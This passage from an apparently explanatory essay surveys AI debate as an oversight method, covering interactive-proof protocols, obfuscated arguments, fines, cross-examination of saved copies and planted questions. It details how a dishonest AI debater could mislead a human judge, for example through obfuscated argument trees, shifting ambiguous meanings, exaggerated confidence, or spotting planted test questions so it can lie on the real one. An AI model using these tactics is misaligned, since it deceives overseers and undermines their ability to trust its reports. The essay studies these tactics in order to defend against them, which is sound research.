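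A fixed number of judgements can also be very large. With $K = 1$, the constants in the 2023 protocol require roughly 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of 1 part in 600. Theorists seldom try to minimise such constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different ones in a computer-checked version of the proof. Still, the theorem shows how the required resources scale with the length of a task, and gives little indication of how much a real debate would need.

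The theorem also assumes that human judgement is right and that the debaters can predict it very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people answer some of the questions wrongly.

### Counting only passed checks

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for human mistakes. In its protocol, one AI system defends a claim and a human questions it, with no second debater. The human can ask anything, but only passed checks count towards accepting the claim.

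The human keeps a running score that starts at 1. Before each check, the human needs an upper limit on how often a false claim would pass it. If a false claim would pass a correctly performed check with probability at most $q$, and the human performs the check correctly with probability at least $c$, then the limit is

$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1-q).$$

Each pass multiplies the score by $1/\bar{q}$, and a single failure ends the review. The human accepts the claim once the score reaches $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If $\delta$ is 5%, the score must reach 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays within $\delta$ whatever the AI system says, as long as the figures for $q$ and $c$ are right.

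Under this scheme, saying "I just know" leaves the score unchanged. If a dishonest debater asserts false claims as often as an honest one asserts true ones, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the assertion isn't evidence either way. The AI system's intuition still has some use, because the human can use the remark to decide what to check next.

The scheme works well when each check has a good chance of catching an error. Suppose an AI system claims that $C$ is the product of two matrices $A$ and $B$. The human uses a calculator to multiply both $AB$ and $C$ by a random list of zeros and ones, then compares the results. If $C$ is wrong, the results will differ at least half the time. Under the human reliability figures that Zhang and colleagues assume, a human who runs five such checks accepts a wrong product at most about 3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time.

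A conference schedule is much harder. Zhang and colleagues consider ten sessions with 100 requirements. One is that Lee, a keynote speaker and panellist, isn't needed in two sessions at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random check finds it only 1% of the time. An organiser who performs checks correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passed checks to reach a score of 20, but has time for only 20 checks, which bring the score to about 1.2. If the organiser follows hunches four times out of five and checks at random otherwise, the number needed rises to 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would be faster, though the organiser could still make mistakes.

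An opponent who has noticed Lee's double booking would reduce all this to a single comparison. Debate's value under the strict rule comes largely from such reductions, but they require the opponent to know where the error is.

Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the protocol on people, but they ran simulations in which one language model questioned another and accepted or rejected its answers, without the prescribed checks or the score. On multiple-choice questions from a very hard test called Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 25% of its right ones, counting only answers that Sonnet never changed. A stronger pair did better, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong first answers and 73% of its right ones. These mixed results suggest why a judge might want checks with known error rates, but they don't show that people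 could carry out such checks.

### What a debater can write out

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out every step in a form a human could check. As Barnes and Christiano point out, human experts often can't do this even when their confidence is justified.

Complexity theory gives a name to what remains when debaters have to write everything down. MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is a class of yes-or-no problems. Merlin, who is powerful but untrustworthy, supplies a proof, and Arthur, who has limited time, checks it with the help of random choices. Formally, a problem is in MA if there is a polynomial-time randomised checker $M$ such that, for every question $x$:

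- If the right answer is yes, some proof $w$ of polynomial length makes $M(x,w)$ accept with probability above 2/3.
- If the right answer is no, every such $w$ makes $M(x,w)$ accept with probability below 1/3.

MA is much like NP, except that the checker can use randomness and make occasional mistakes. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. Under the original theorem about debate, a judge could trust conclusions in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is much larger than MA.

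In the comments on their post, a reader proposed that each debater write out a full argument in advance, in language the judge can understand. The opponent could then quote any passage and demand support for it. The reply was that this works, and is close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only when the whole argument is short enough to write down.

An argument that a human can check could be much longer than the AI system's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a theoretical objection to this. Human thinking and AI reasoning are both computations, and on a widely held view, any computation can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. But that slowdown can still be enormous. If an AI system solves a problem in 10,000 steps and the human version takes the square of that number, a debater would have to write out 100 million steps.

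Excluding intuitive claims affects safety as well as usefulness. Barnes and Christiano want a model to tell its supervisors what consequences it predicts for any plan it recommends. If the model predicts a bad outcome because the plan resembles many that went wrong, the strict rule gives its warning no weight. A supervisor can reduce this problem by treating an unproven claim as unresolved instead of false, as Zhang and colleagues do when a review runs out of time. But a debate used for training must have a winner, and a model that loses whenever it relies on its intuitions will learn not to report them.

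### A false argument with no obvious flaw

Debaters might avoid writing everything out by expanding only the step in dispute. Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each one would take another 1,000 to explain to a human. The full explanation would have a million steps. But if Alice writes her 1,000 steps, Bob challenges one, and she explains only that one, she writes 2,000. Dividing the explanation into more levels would save even more steps.

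This works only if Bob knows which step to challenge. When Alice's steps are too hard for a human to judge, they may also be too hard for Bob. Alice can then give answers, at least one of them false, that neither debater can verify. Bob knows that her conclusion is wrong but can't tell which answer is false, so his only rebuttal is the intuitive claim that there must be a mistake somewhere.

The RSA-2048 example from the previous section shows how this happens, though it needs a small correction. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one below its square root and one above. If $X$ is below the square root, the second claim is clearly false, because the larger prime is above $X$. If $X$ is above the square root, the first claim is clearly false, because the smaller prime is below $X$. An honest debater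 who knows this can easily answer the first challenge.

The dishonest debater can avoid this by considering only numbers up to the square root, since every composite number has a prime factor in that range. The debater now claims that there is no prime factor below $X$ and none from $X$ up to the square root. Exactly one of these claims is false, and the honest debater doesn't know which. Each correct choice would halve the range, so about 1,024 correct choices would be enough to find the factor. If the dishonest debater instead divides the range into a million intervals and claims for each one that it contains no factor, 999,999 of the claims are true.

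The dishonest debater can still reply that some step in the honest debater's proof that RSA-2048 is composite must be wrong. A judge who checks a few steps from each side's argument will almost certainly find them all correct.

One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest proof. That seems feasible here because proofs of this kind are short, while the dishonest debater could never finish listing and checking all the possible factors. The danger comes when the honest argument is also too long to check in full.

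### A construction in logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe that works for any false claim $F$. The dishonest debater chooses a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, as far as anyone in the debate knows, and makes two claims: $A$, and $A \Rightarrow F$. Together these imply $F$. The debater then defends each of them in the same way, with two more uncertain statements, $B$ and $C$. This gives four leaves:

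- (1.1) $B \Rightarrow A$
- (1.2) $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- (2.1) $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- (2.2) $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

The argument is logically valid. The first two leaves imply $A$, the last two imply $A \Rightarrow F$, and together these imply $F$. Since $F$ is false, at least one leaf must be false.

Exactly one of the four implications is false. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Suppose first that $A$ is true. Then (1.1) and (1.2) are true, because each ends in $A$. But $A \Rightarrow F$ is false. If $C$ is true, (2.1) is false because its first part is true and its second part is false, and (2.2) is true because its first part is false. If $C$ is false, (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, for the same reasons.

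Now suppose $A$ is false. Then $A \Rightarrow F$ is true, so (2.1) and (2.2) are both true. If $B$ is true, (1.1) is false and (1.2) is true. If $B$ is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false.

| $A$ | Other statement that matters | The one false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| True | $C$ is true | (2.1) |
| True | $C$ is false | (2.2) |
| False | $B$ is true | (1.1) |
| False | $B$ is false | (1.2) |

If the three statements are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one. The dishonest debater can repeat the procedure as many times as they like, and each further level doubles the number of leaves while keeping exactly one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, each with a 99.9% chance of being true.

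An honest debater who knew whether the right ten statements were true could go directly to the false leaf. Otherwise, they can only say that each leaf has about a 0.1% chance of being false, which sounds like a reason to accept any one leaf. Barnes and Christiano's rules also allow conditional estimates, so the honest debater can say that $A$ has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is, $A \Rightarrow F$ is certainly false. This describes the contradiction correctly but doesn't show where the error is.

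This is an obfuscated argument, and the strict rule alone doesn't prevent it. Even if the judge could check any leaf on request, there may be far too many to check them all.

If neither debater can find an error, the judge faces the same dilemma as when a debater says "I just know". Accepting the argument loses soundness, and rejecting it until every step has been checked loses completeness.

### The physics debates

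Barnes and Christiano came across the problem while using physics questions to test debate on people. William Saunders built the web interface, and Joe Collman helped develop the rules. Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez took part in many of the debates, and several contractors also took part.

The team first recruited judges through Positly, an online service, but many of their judgements were poor, apparently because some judges were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. So the team added a screening test in which judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics requirement kept out people who could have solved the debate questions themselves. Debaters could also ask a separate person what a question's wording meant, so that they wouldn't spend the debate arguing about definitions.

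Barnes and Christiano published argument trees for false answers to three problems, about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, to illustrate obfuscated arguments. Each point in a tree is a smaller question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers together support the dishonest answer to the larger question. Barnes and Christiano found no easy way to locate the flaw without looking at every point, and at the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake.

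They then looked for features that might give such arguments away. One possible feature is that an obfuscated argument isn't the debater's reason for believing the answer. But the same may be true of an honest argument. An honest physicist may have reached the answer partly through shortcuts and instincts that a strict judge won't accept. The physicist then has to construct a different argument for the judge, just as the dishonest debater does.

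Another possible sign is length, together with a structure in which one error ruins the whole argument, but honest arguments had this structure too. One honest tree that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison had about 30 points with less than half of it expanded. In its leaves, the honest and dishonest debaters disagreed by at most about 4 percentage points, so the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side. Barnes and Christiano think this is probably too much to ask. Even 99% confidence may not be enough, because a judge who is that sure of each of 60 independent steps should be only about 55% sure of a conclusion that needs all of them.

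The honest side's argument tree for the iceberg question had more than 20 points and had reached a leaf on only one branch. Barnes and Christiano thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one of its points, because they hadn't considered what supporting quotations Wikipedia could provide. They would have had to reorganise that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg. So writing a checkable argument can be hard even for people who know the right answer.

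All this is evidence that the problem can occur in ordinary reasoning, but not of how often it would. Barnes and Christiano say that, as far as they can tell, they can construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied. They give examples but did not measure how often such arguments win. When a reader asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, Barnes answered that they hadn't done so systematically and would be excited to see such experiments. She added that people may not be naturally good at this strategy, but machine learning models might be. The benefit to the dishonest side was less clear in free-form debates, because a liar there has many simpler tricks.

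The same reader wondered whether the problem was specific to physics, and the published examples aren't enough to tell. In some subjects, a dishonest debater may have fewer uncertain statements to build on, or an honest one may have better ways to find mistakes.

### Banning fragile arguments

A natural reply is to ban arguments that one small error can overturn. Li and colleagues make this rule precise. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob can either choose one to debate further or show that the breakdown is too sensitive to errors, in which case Alice loses.

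In their example, Alice says that a claim is justified because most published papers in the field support it. If she says that two-thirds of the papers support it when at most half do, she must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from those she lists as supporting the claim, and he has at least a $\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$ chance of finding a misreported one. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could be enough to create her majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rule lets him object to the argument itself.

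Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number $\rho$, which is 4 in the first case. Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of choosing a false subclaim at each level, or $1/\rho^d$ over $d$ levels. With 99 subclaims at every split and five levels, the full tree has about 9.5 billion leaves to check. But if $\rho$ is 4 throughout, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a falsehood, so about 5,000 repetitions would catch Alice more than 99% of the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) had already covered the same class of problems with a protocol in which the second AI system estimates probabilities.

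The ban is well motivated because, if each step depends on fuzzy human judgement, a judge should be suspicious of an argument that a single error could overturn. Real evidence is often less fragile, since a conclusion supported by many studies will usually survive a mistake in one of them.

In the logic construction, each claim rests on two smaller ones that must both be true, so $\rho = 2$. A ban with a limit of 4 would allow this argument, but after ten levels Bob has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf, the same as if he had picked a leaf at random. A limit below 2 would exclude the argument, but it would also exclude every honest argument that needs two things to be true at once, including many of the honest physics arguments.

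Choosing questions more cleverly is also unlikely to help. Li and colleagues prove that if a protocol treats human judgement as an oracle that it can only query, finding a flaw reliably takes on the order of $\rho^d$ queries, even with the best breakdown of the problem. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about how human judgements relate to one another.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find a similar limit when there is no second debater. A single AI system can convince a judge who makes only a few spot checks if the result would survive a small share of wrong answers. But if the result depends on every answer being right, the judge may have to check them all. They suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority view. This should help against occasional mistakes, but it wouldn't do much against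 an obfuscated argument. Asking 100 people about each of 1,024 leaves produces 102,400 answers, and a liar would need to misreport only about 50 of them to hide the false leaf.

Chen, Kalai and Xi also have a method that needs only one query to the oracle for questions whose answers follow a strict algebraic pattern. A database can be put in that form, but nobody has shown that human judgement follows such a pattern.

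### Debating whether an argument is obfuscated

The reader who asked about other experts also suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the dishonest argument is obfuscated. The debaters would argue about whether someone who understood the subject should be able to find an error if there was one. This could work well in the RSA-2048 case, because a mistake in the honest proof should be much easier to find than a factor. If nobody finds a mistake, that is evidence for the honest proof but almost no evidence about the dishonest argument.

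In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one commenter suggested that obfuscated arguments might be possible only in circumstances that a judge could learn to recognise. Such arguments have to spread the chance of error thinly over many steps, and in some subjects it may be possible to show that this is hard. A reply pointed out that weaker versions are common. When someone asks for the best option, a debater can offer the best it has found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. The judge could then give one side more computing time and see whether the answer changes. This probably wouldn't help with factoring, where extra work yields nothing until it finds a factor.

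Barnes agrees that debating whether an argument is obfuscated is the obvious next step, but she worries that the honest debater may have no argument to offer there either. A physicist may feel that an approach will get messy, as Barnes did about roundabout arguments in mechanics, but can point only to experience with similar problems. The dishonest argument can succeed even when the expert suspects it. As Barnes says, it is enough that the expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge.

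The new debate therefore depends on another intuitive claim. The dishonest debater can say that the honest proof looks messy too, and a judge who follows the strict rule has to ignore both remarks.

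## The view that an intuitive claim may stand if the debater can be tested on it

A judge can accept a debater's hunch for the time being, as long as the debater risks something if it turns out to be false. People often treat experts this way. A fire crew will leave a building because its commander feels that the floor is unsafe, without asking for reasons, but a commander who kept giving that order when the floor was safe would lose the crew's trust.

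This works in a debate only if false claims fail the test more often than true ones. The debater must also be able to pass without giving an argument for the claim, since it doesn't have one.

### A hunch as a forecast of the judge's opinion

In *Argument, intuition, and recursion*, Christiano treats an intuition as a forecast of what somebody would conclude after examining the arguments. He imagines that Alice and Bob disagree about a complicated question and that Judy, an observer, wants to learn the answer:

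1. Alice explains her view in terms of her answers to simpler questions, and Bob says which of these he disputes.
2. They talk until they mean the same thing by each question and have taken each other's opinion into account. If they still disagree, they pick their most significant disagreement and treat it in the same way.
3. They stop when no significant disagreement is left, or when the question is simple enough for Judy to settle.
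4. At least one of them has now learned that they were wrong about what Judy would believe. They adjust their intuitions, including how much they respect each other's opinions, and start again from the top.

Under this procedure, when Alice says "the passport office will be late", she is predicting that Judy would come to believe this if she looked into the matter. Alice doesn't have to give an argument, but Judy can check the prediction.

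Judy will check very few of these predictions, because Alice and Bob may differ on an astronomical number of smaller questions. Christiano hopes each check will have wide effects. If Alice learns from one dispute that she relies too much on historical analogies, she will answer many other questions differently. He thinks nearly all the important work in reasoning happens through corrections of this kind rather than through changed answers to single questions.

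Alice and Bob also have a reason to stop contradicting each other. Suppose that Alice always says 90% when Bob says 10%, that each is right half the time, and that Judy deducts the square of the error. Each then loses an average of 0.41 points per question, while answering with the midpoint would lose only 0.25. If they keep disagreeing anyway, Judy can take the midpoint herself, or give more weight to whichever of them has been right more often.

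Christiano says he can offer little empirical evidence that the method works well. The method can at best draw out the consequences of Judy's own beliefs and standards of evidence, so if she would still be wrong after hearing everything, the best forecaster will predict her mistake. It also doesn't help when Bob says he has seen some piece of evidence and Alice doesn't believe him, as happens with many intuitive claims in a debate.

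Alice and Bob are also trying to learn from each other, whereas debaters are trying to win. Christiano suggests that betting might sometimes work better than trusting them to be reasonable, as long as both Alice and Bob care enough about Judy's opinion to pay to influence it. Competing debaters do care about the judge's opinion, but Christiano doesn't work out how large the stakes would need to be.

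### How large a fine has to be

Suppose the judge provisionally accepts intuitive claims but has each one properly checked with probability $p$. A claim that stands is worth $G$ to the debater. If it fails the check, the debater loses that gain and also incurs a penalty $F$. Let $d$ now be the probability that a false claim fails the check, and $f$ the probability that a true claim does.

A false claim earns the debater $(1-pd)G - pdF$ on average, and a true one earns $(1-pf)G - pfF$. The fine should make the first amount negative and leave the second positive, which requires

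$$\frac{1-pd}{pd} < \frac{F}{G} < \frac{1-pf}{pf}.$$

Suppose the judge checks 10% of claims, and each check has an 80% chance of catching a false claim and a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true one. If a debater gains $G$ from each claim that stands, a fine below $11.5G$ makes lying profitable on average. With a fine above $199G$, true claims also lose on average, so an honest debater does better not to make them. With a fine of $20G$, a lie loses $0.68G$ on average and a true claim earns about $0.9G$.

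If $d$ equals $f$, the two limits are equal and no fine works. Checking more or fewer claims doesn't change this. Checking 1% of claims instead of 10% moves the limits to 124 and 1,999, but the ratio between them stays about the same, because it depends mainly on how much more often the check rejects false claims than true ones.

A useful check therefore has to establish the truth without relying on the debater's argument, for example by waiting to see when the passport arrives or paying an independent expert to investigate. An intuitive claim is one for which the debater has no argument, so demanding one would fail true claims almost as often as false ones. In an earlier example, debaters could argue for only 5% of their true intuitive claims and 2% of their false ones. With those figures, $d$ is 98% and $f$ is 95%, so the fine has to fall between 9.2 and 9.5 times the gain, and no judge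 could set it that precisely.

Debaters may also be unsure whether their own hunches are true. With the original figures, a fine in effect sets the confidence a debater needs before it is worth making a claim:

| Fine, as a multiple of the gain | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 25 | 55% |
| 50 | 81% |
| 100 | 93% |

If the penalty is 50 times the gain, an honest debater will withhold a hunch it is 75% sure of, even though the judge might have found it useful.

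Making the debater lose the debate when a claim fails isn't enough to deter lying. A debater defending a false answer will probably lose anyway if it doesn't make the claim, so an automatic loss only removes what it gained by lying, which is a fine of zero in the formula. The fine has to be deducted from a separate score that training also depends on.

Training will also change $d$. A debater penalized for failed lies will look for lies that pass the check. If it finds enough of them to lower $d$ from 80% to 20%, the minimum penalty needed to deter lying rises from 11.5 to 49 times the gain, so a penalty of 20 times the gain is no longer enough. Deterrence also weakens if the debater can guess which claims the judge will test, because it can then lie freely about the others.

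### Letting debaters say how sure they are

A judge could avoid silencing the 75% hunch by asking for a probability and scoring it with the logarithmic rule described earlier. In Barnes and Christiano's example of a debater who says 99.99% where 98% is honest, the exaggerator's average loss against the honest debater, measured in bits, is

$$0.98\log_2\frac{0.98}{0.9999} + 0.02\log_2\frac{0.02}{0.0001} \approx -0.03 + 0.15 = 0.12.$$

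One failure cancels the gains from more than 260 successes. But failures are rare, so over ten such claims the exaggerator still comes out ahead 82% of the time. This is why Barnes and Christiano train debaters to maximise their expected score rather than their chance of winning. If each debate rewarded whoever scored higher in it, training would favour exaggeration.

Unlike a fixed fine, this score favours honest probabilities however rarely the judge checks. If checks settle one claim in 100, the exaggerator still loses, though only 0.0012 bits per claim on average. But the debater also wants to win the debate. If exaggerating raises its chance of winning by one percentage point, the score will deter it only if a bit is worth more than eight wins. And if nobody will ever settle a claim, the debater can give any probability without penalty.

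Recursion payments let a debater stake points on knowing where an error is. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, both debaters say after each round whether they are willing to give up a small number of points to choose where the debate goes next. If one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. When the rules instead gave the choice to a random debater each time, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and prevent the debate from ever reaching a point that the judge could understand.

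Suppose finding the error earns one point, each choice of branch deducts 0.01 points, and the error is 20 choices down. The whole search then deducts 0.2 points. A debater who picks the right branch 95% of the time will find the error 36% of the time, so the search is worthwhile. At 90%, the debater will find it only 12% of the time and should not search.

This is a good test for hunches about where an argument goes wrong. Alice can follow her hunch about Bob's argument without justifying it, and the judge learns whether she was right by seeing where the path ends. But the path has to end in something the judge can check, and the judge can't check Bob's unsupported claim about the passport office.

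### Questioning a saved copy

Dishonest debaters in the OpenAI experiments often relied on ambiguity. A debater would claim that $X$ is true and that $X$ implies the answer, using a statement $X$ with one meaning that was true and another that implied the answer. When the opponent attacked either claim, the debater switched to the meaning that made that claim true.

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down in advance every claim they might need, but a debate could branch in far too many ways for that. When Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, she suggested questioning a version of the debater that didn't know what had happened later in the debate.

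Barnes and colleagues turned this into a rule for cross-examination. A debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and writes a question of at most 200 characters. A copy of the opponent, saved immediately after it made the statement, answers without knowing which branch the debate took. The debater can ask the question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer helps most.

They illustrate the rule with an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The honest debater asks a saved copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice:

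- If it means only the ice, the displacement may well increase, but it doesn't follow that the water spills over. That would need an increase in the total displacement.
- If it means the ice and the air, the honest debater can attack the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking.
- If the copy refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that doesn't help, quotes the evasion to the judge.

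If a copy picks its answer at random, it will contradict itself within ten tries 99.8% of the time. If it keeps giving the same answer, the debater is committed to that answer, and the opponent can attack the half of the argument that it makes false. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, though this again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

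The honest debater also has to predict what the saved copy will say. Barnes and colleagues assume it can because both debaters are copies of one model. A reader doubted this, arguing that two copies of him working on different puzzles wouldn't know each other's solutions. The reply was that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their weights, in effect consulting one running model twice.

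Barnes and colleagues also suspect that the game has no equilibrium. A dishonest debater benefits if its copies agree with one another but still surprise the opponent, which is the same model. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must choose the same move but cannot coordinate in secret.

### Consistent and wrong

Cross-examination catches debaters who need a statement to mean different things at different times. "The passport office will deliver by Friday" has one clear meaning, and Bob needs only that one. If the honest debater asks copies of Bob for details, such as which office he means or how sure he is, they may well invent the same answers. When the police question two suspects separately, matching stories are evidence of truth because different people would probably invent different details, but copies of one model that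 have read the same transcript are much more likely to invent the same ones.

A debater who sincerely believes something false is even harder to catch. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives a well-known example of a false intuition. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, but about half of the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

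Ten saved copies of a student who believes the ball costs 10 cents would all give that answer, so comparing them would not reveal the error. One further question would, because the judge can calculate that a 10-cent ball means a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20 instead of $1.10.

Another of their examples has no such weakness. Julie, who is about to graduate, could read fluently at the age of four, and people have to guess her average grade. Most guess a grade as impressive as her early reading, which is too high, because early reading is a weak predictor of university grades. A debater who made this mistake could answer many questions about Julie without contradicting itself. The judge would need data on many other students to find the error.

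Cross-examination can also count against honest debaters. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians used personality tests to diagnose patients. The researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements, and on new patients the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The clinicians had some knowledge but applied it inconsistently. A judge who treated every inconsistency as a lie would discard that knowledge.

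Letting the questioner pick the most damaging of ten answers makes this worse. If an honest debater gives a stray answer 2% of the time, at least one of the ten answers will be stray 18% of the time. A judge who saw all ten could ignore a single stray answer, or average the answers when the question asks for an estimate. Averaging should make honest estimates more accurate, but it won't correct an error that all ten copies share.

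### Questions with planted answers

When nobody can check a claim directly, the opponent may still be able to test whether the debater could know such a thing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how this might work in the factoring example, where Alice claims that none of her intervals contains a factor of a huge number. Bob can't factor that number, but he can multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes.

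Suppose Bob asks ten such questions and arranges for the answer to be yes about half the time. If Alice can't factor large numbers, she has to guess, and she will get all ten right about once in 1,024 attempts. If she can, she will get them all right without having to explain how. Similarly, if a pathologist says she can recognise a rare tumour at a glance, a hospital could test her on slides from patients whose diagnosis it has since confirmed.

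The method works only if Bob can produce questions whose answers he secretly knows and if Alice cannot tell these questions from the ones that come up in the debate.

Bob can't always produce such questions. A cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a string that looks random, and nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the output. In a proof-of-work problem, like those that Bitcoin miners solve, Bob receives a random string and has to find a second string such that hashing the two together gives an output of a required form. To plant a question, he would need a random-looking first string and a second string that he knows will work with it, but finding such a pair is as hard as the problem he wants to test Alice on.

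A small change makes planting a solution easy. If the task is to find an input that hashes to a given output, Bob can pick any input, hash it and ask Alice about the result. He knows a solution, but the output looks random to her. This seems easier because Bob can now choose the output to fit the answer. He can do the same with some other problems. For example, he can hide a group of mutual friends in a large social network by choosing the group first and then adding the other friendships at random.

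*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether theorists could guarantee planted questions by restricting debates to suitable problems, for example by requiring that every problem come with its opposite. Bob could then pick any route on a map and any length. If the route was no longer than that length, he would ask whether a route that short existed. Otherwise, he would ask whether a longer one did. He would know a solution either way. But although the shortest route is easy to find, finding the longest route that never visits a place twice is extremely hard in general. The restriction would therefore force an honest Alice to answer questions that no practical debater could solve.

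Alice must be unable to recognise planted questions because the test measures only her ability. The pathologist may identify every slide in the examination correctly and then lie about the patient in dispute. She can't do this safely if the disputed slide might be one of the planted ones. A debater might recognise planted questions by their wording or by the lack of a debate around them. In the factoring example, it could easily tell Bob's number from RSA-2048, which is famous.

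### "I don't know"

A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* asked why the fresh copy of Alice couldn't answer that it didn't know. Under the proposed rules, that answer would work. If the copy commits to a false answer, Bob can make that the subject of the debate and win. But if it says it doesn't know, Bob has to go back and choose one of Alice's original steps, which he couldn't do in the first place.

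The judge can't simply penalise the answer, because it may be honest. Alice might know a great deal about the number in the debate and nothing about Bob's, perhaps because she chose the original primes herself. The reply to the reader was that the judge would need some reason to think the two questions were similarly difficult. Then, if Alice kept saying "I don't know" to similar questions, that would be evidence that she didn't reliably know the answer to the original one. But nobody had found a useful way to formalise this assumption, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues later turned to a different protocol, prover-estimator debate.

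Bob could make the evasion harder by mixing Alice's original questions with his own and putting them all to the fresh copy. If the copy says "I don't know" to everything, it contradicts what Alice claimed in the debate, and if it answers everything, Bob's questions will expose it. To avoid both, it must tell the two sets apart, answering the original questions and declining Bob's. This is easy for a well-known number but may be very hard for an unfamiliar one. However, an honest Alice with special knowledge of one number would also answer the original questions and decline the others, so the judge would still have to decide how plausible such knowledge is.

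In some subjects planting is impossible because nobody knows the answers. If a debater claims to sense that an economic policy will fail in ten years, Bob has no current policies with known results to ask about. He can ask about past policies, but the model's training data may include their results.

### When a track record deserves trust

A judge who can't test a claim or plant questions about it might ask how often the debater has been right about similar things. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people should trust an expert's intuition only if the situation contains cues that predict the outcome and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them.

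Both conditions hold for experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care. Researchers found that some nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests did, although at first the nurses couldn't explain how. By going through particular cases with them, the researchers identified the cues they were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Hospitals have since taught the cues to new nurses. This suggests that questioning can sometimes turn an intuitive claim into an argument, although in this case it took trained interviewers.

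Stock traders don't meet the conditions, because any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have affected it. Kahneman and Klein also cite a long study of political forecasts, in which highly educated experts did no better at long-term predictions than untrained newspaper readers.

Kahneman and Klein don't accept confidence as evidence that an intuition is sound. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure that he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein say that people often feel confident because their information is consistent, even when it is poor. That consistency would also help them get through a cross-examination.

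A judge can use the two conditions without relying on the debater's manner. A debater trained to sound convincing can't change whether passport delays follow a pattern. The judge will find it harder to tell whether the model had enough opportunity to learn the pattern. *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff* adds that experts need timely and reliable feedback to learn from experience. A model that has read a million predictions about passports may have seen very few reports of when the passports arrived.

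The model can't fill this gap from memory. In Barnes's example, two debaters disagree about how to approach a mechanics problem. One says that arguments from energy have worked better in its experience, and the other says the same of arguments from forces. Either could be right, but neither remembers which training problems it got right with which method. A debater's claim about its own track record is therefore another intuitive claim.

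At least in mechanics, the judge could build a new track record by giving copies of the model hundreds of fresh problems with known answers, telling some copies to use energy and others to use forces. To be 95% confident that a method fails less than 1% of the time, the judge needs 299 successes in a row. The judge would have to repeat this for each heuristic that a debater relied on.

A debater with a good record on test questions may be less reliable on the question in dispute. Kahneman and Klein think most experts are reliable at some parts of their job and not at others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors may be good at checking accounts but much worse at spotting fraud. A judge can build a record only from questions with known answers, but needs the debaters most for questions whose answers nobody knows. The more the two kinds of question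 differ, the less the judge can infer from the record.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true. Debate training could have a similar effect if the judge tends to believe confident claims. A model that made such claims would build an excellent record of wins whether or not they were true.

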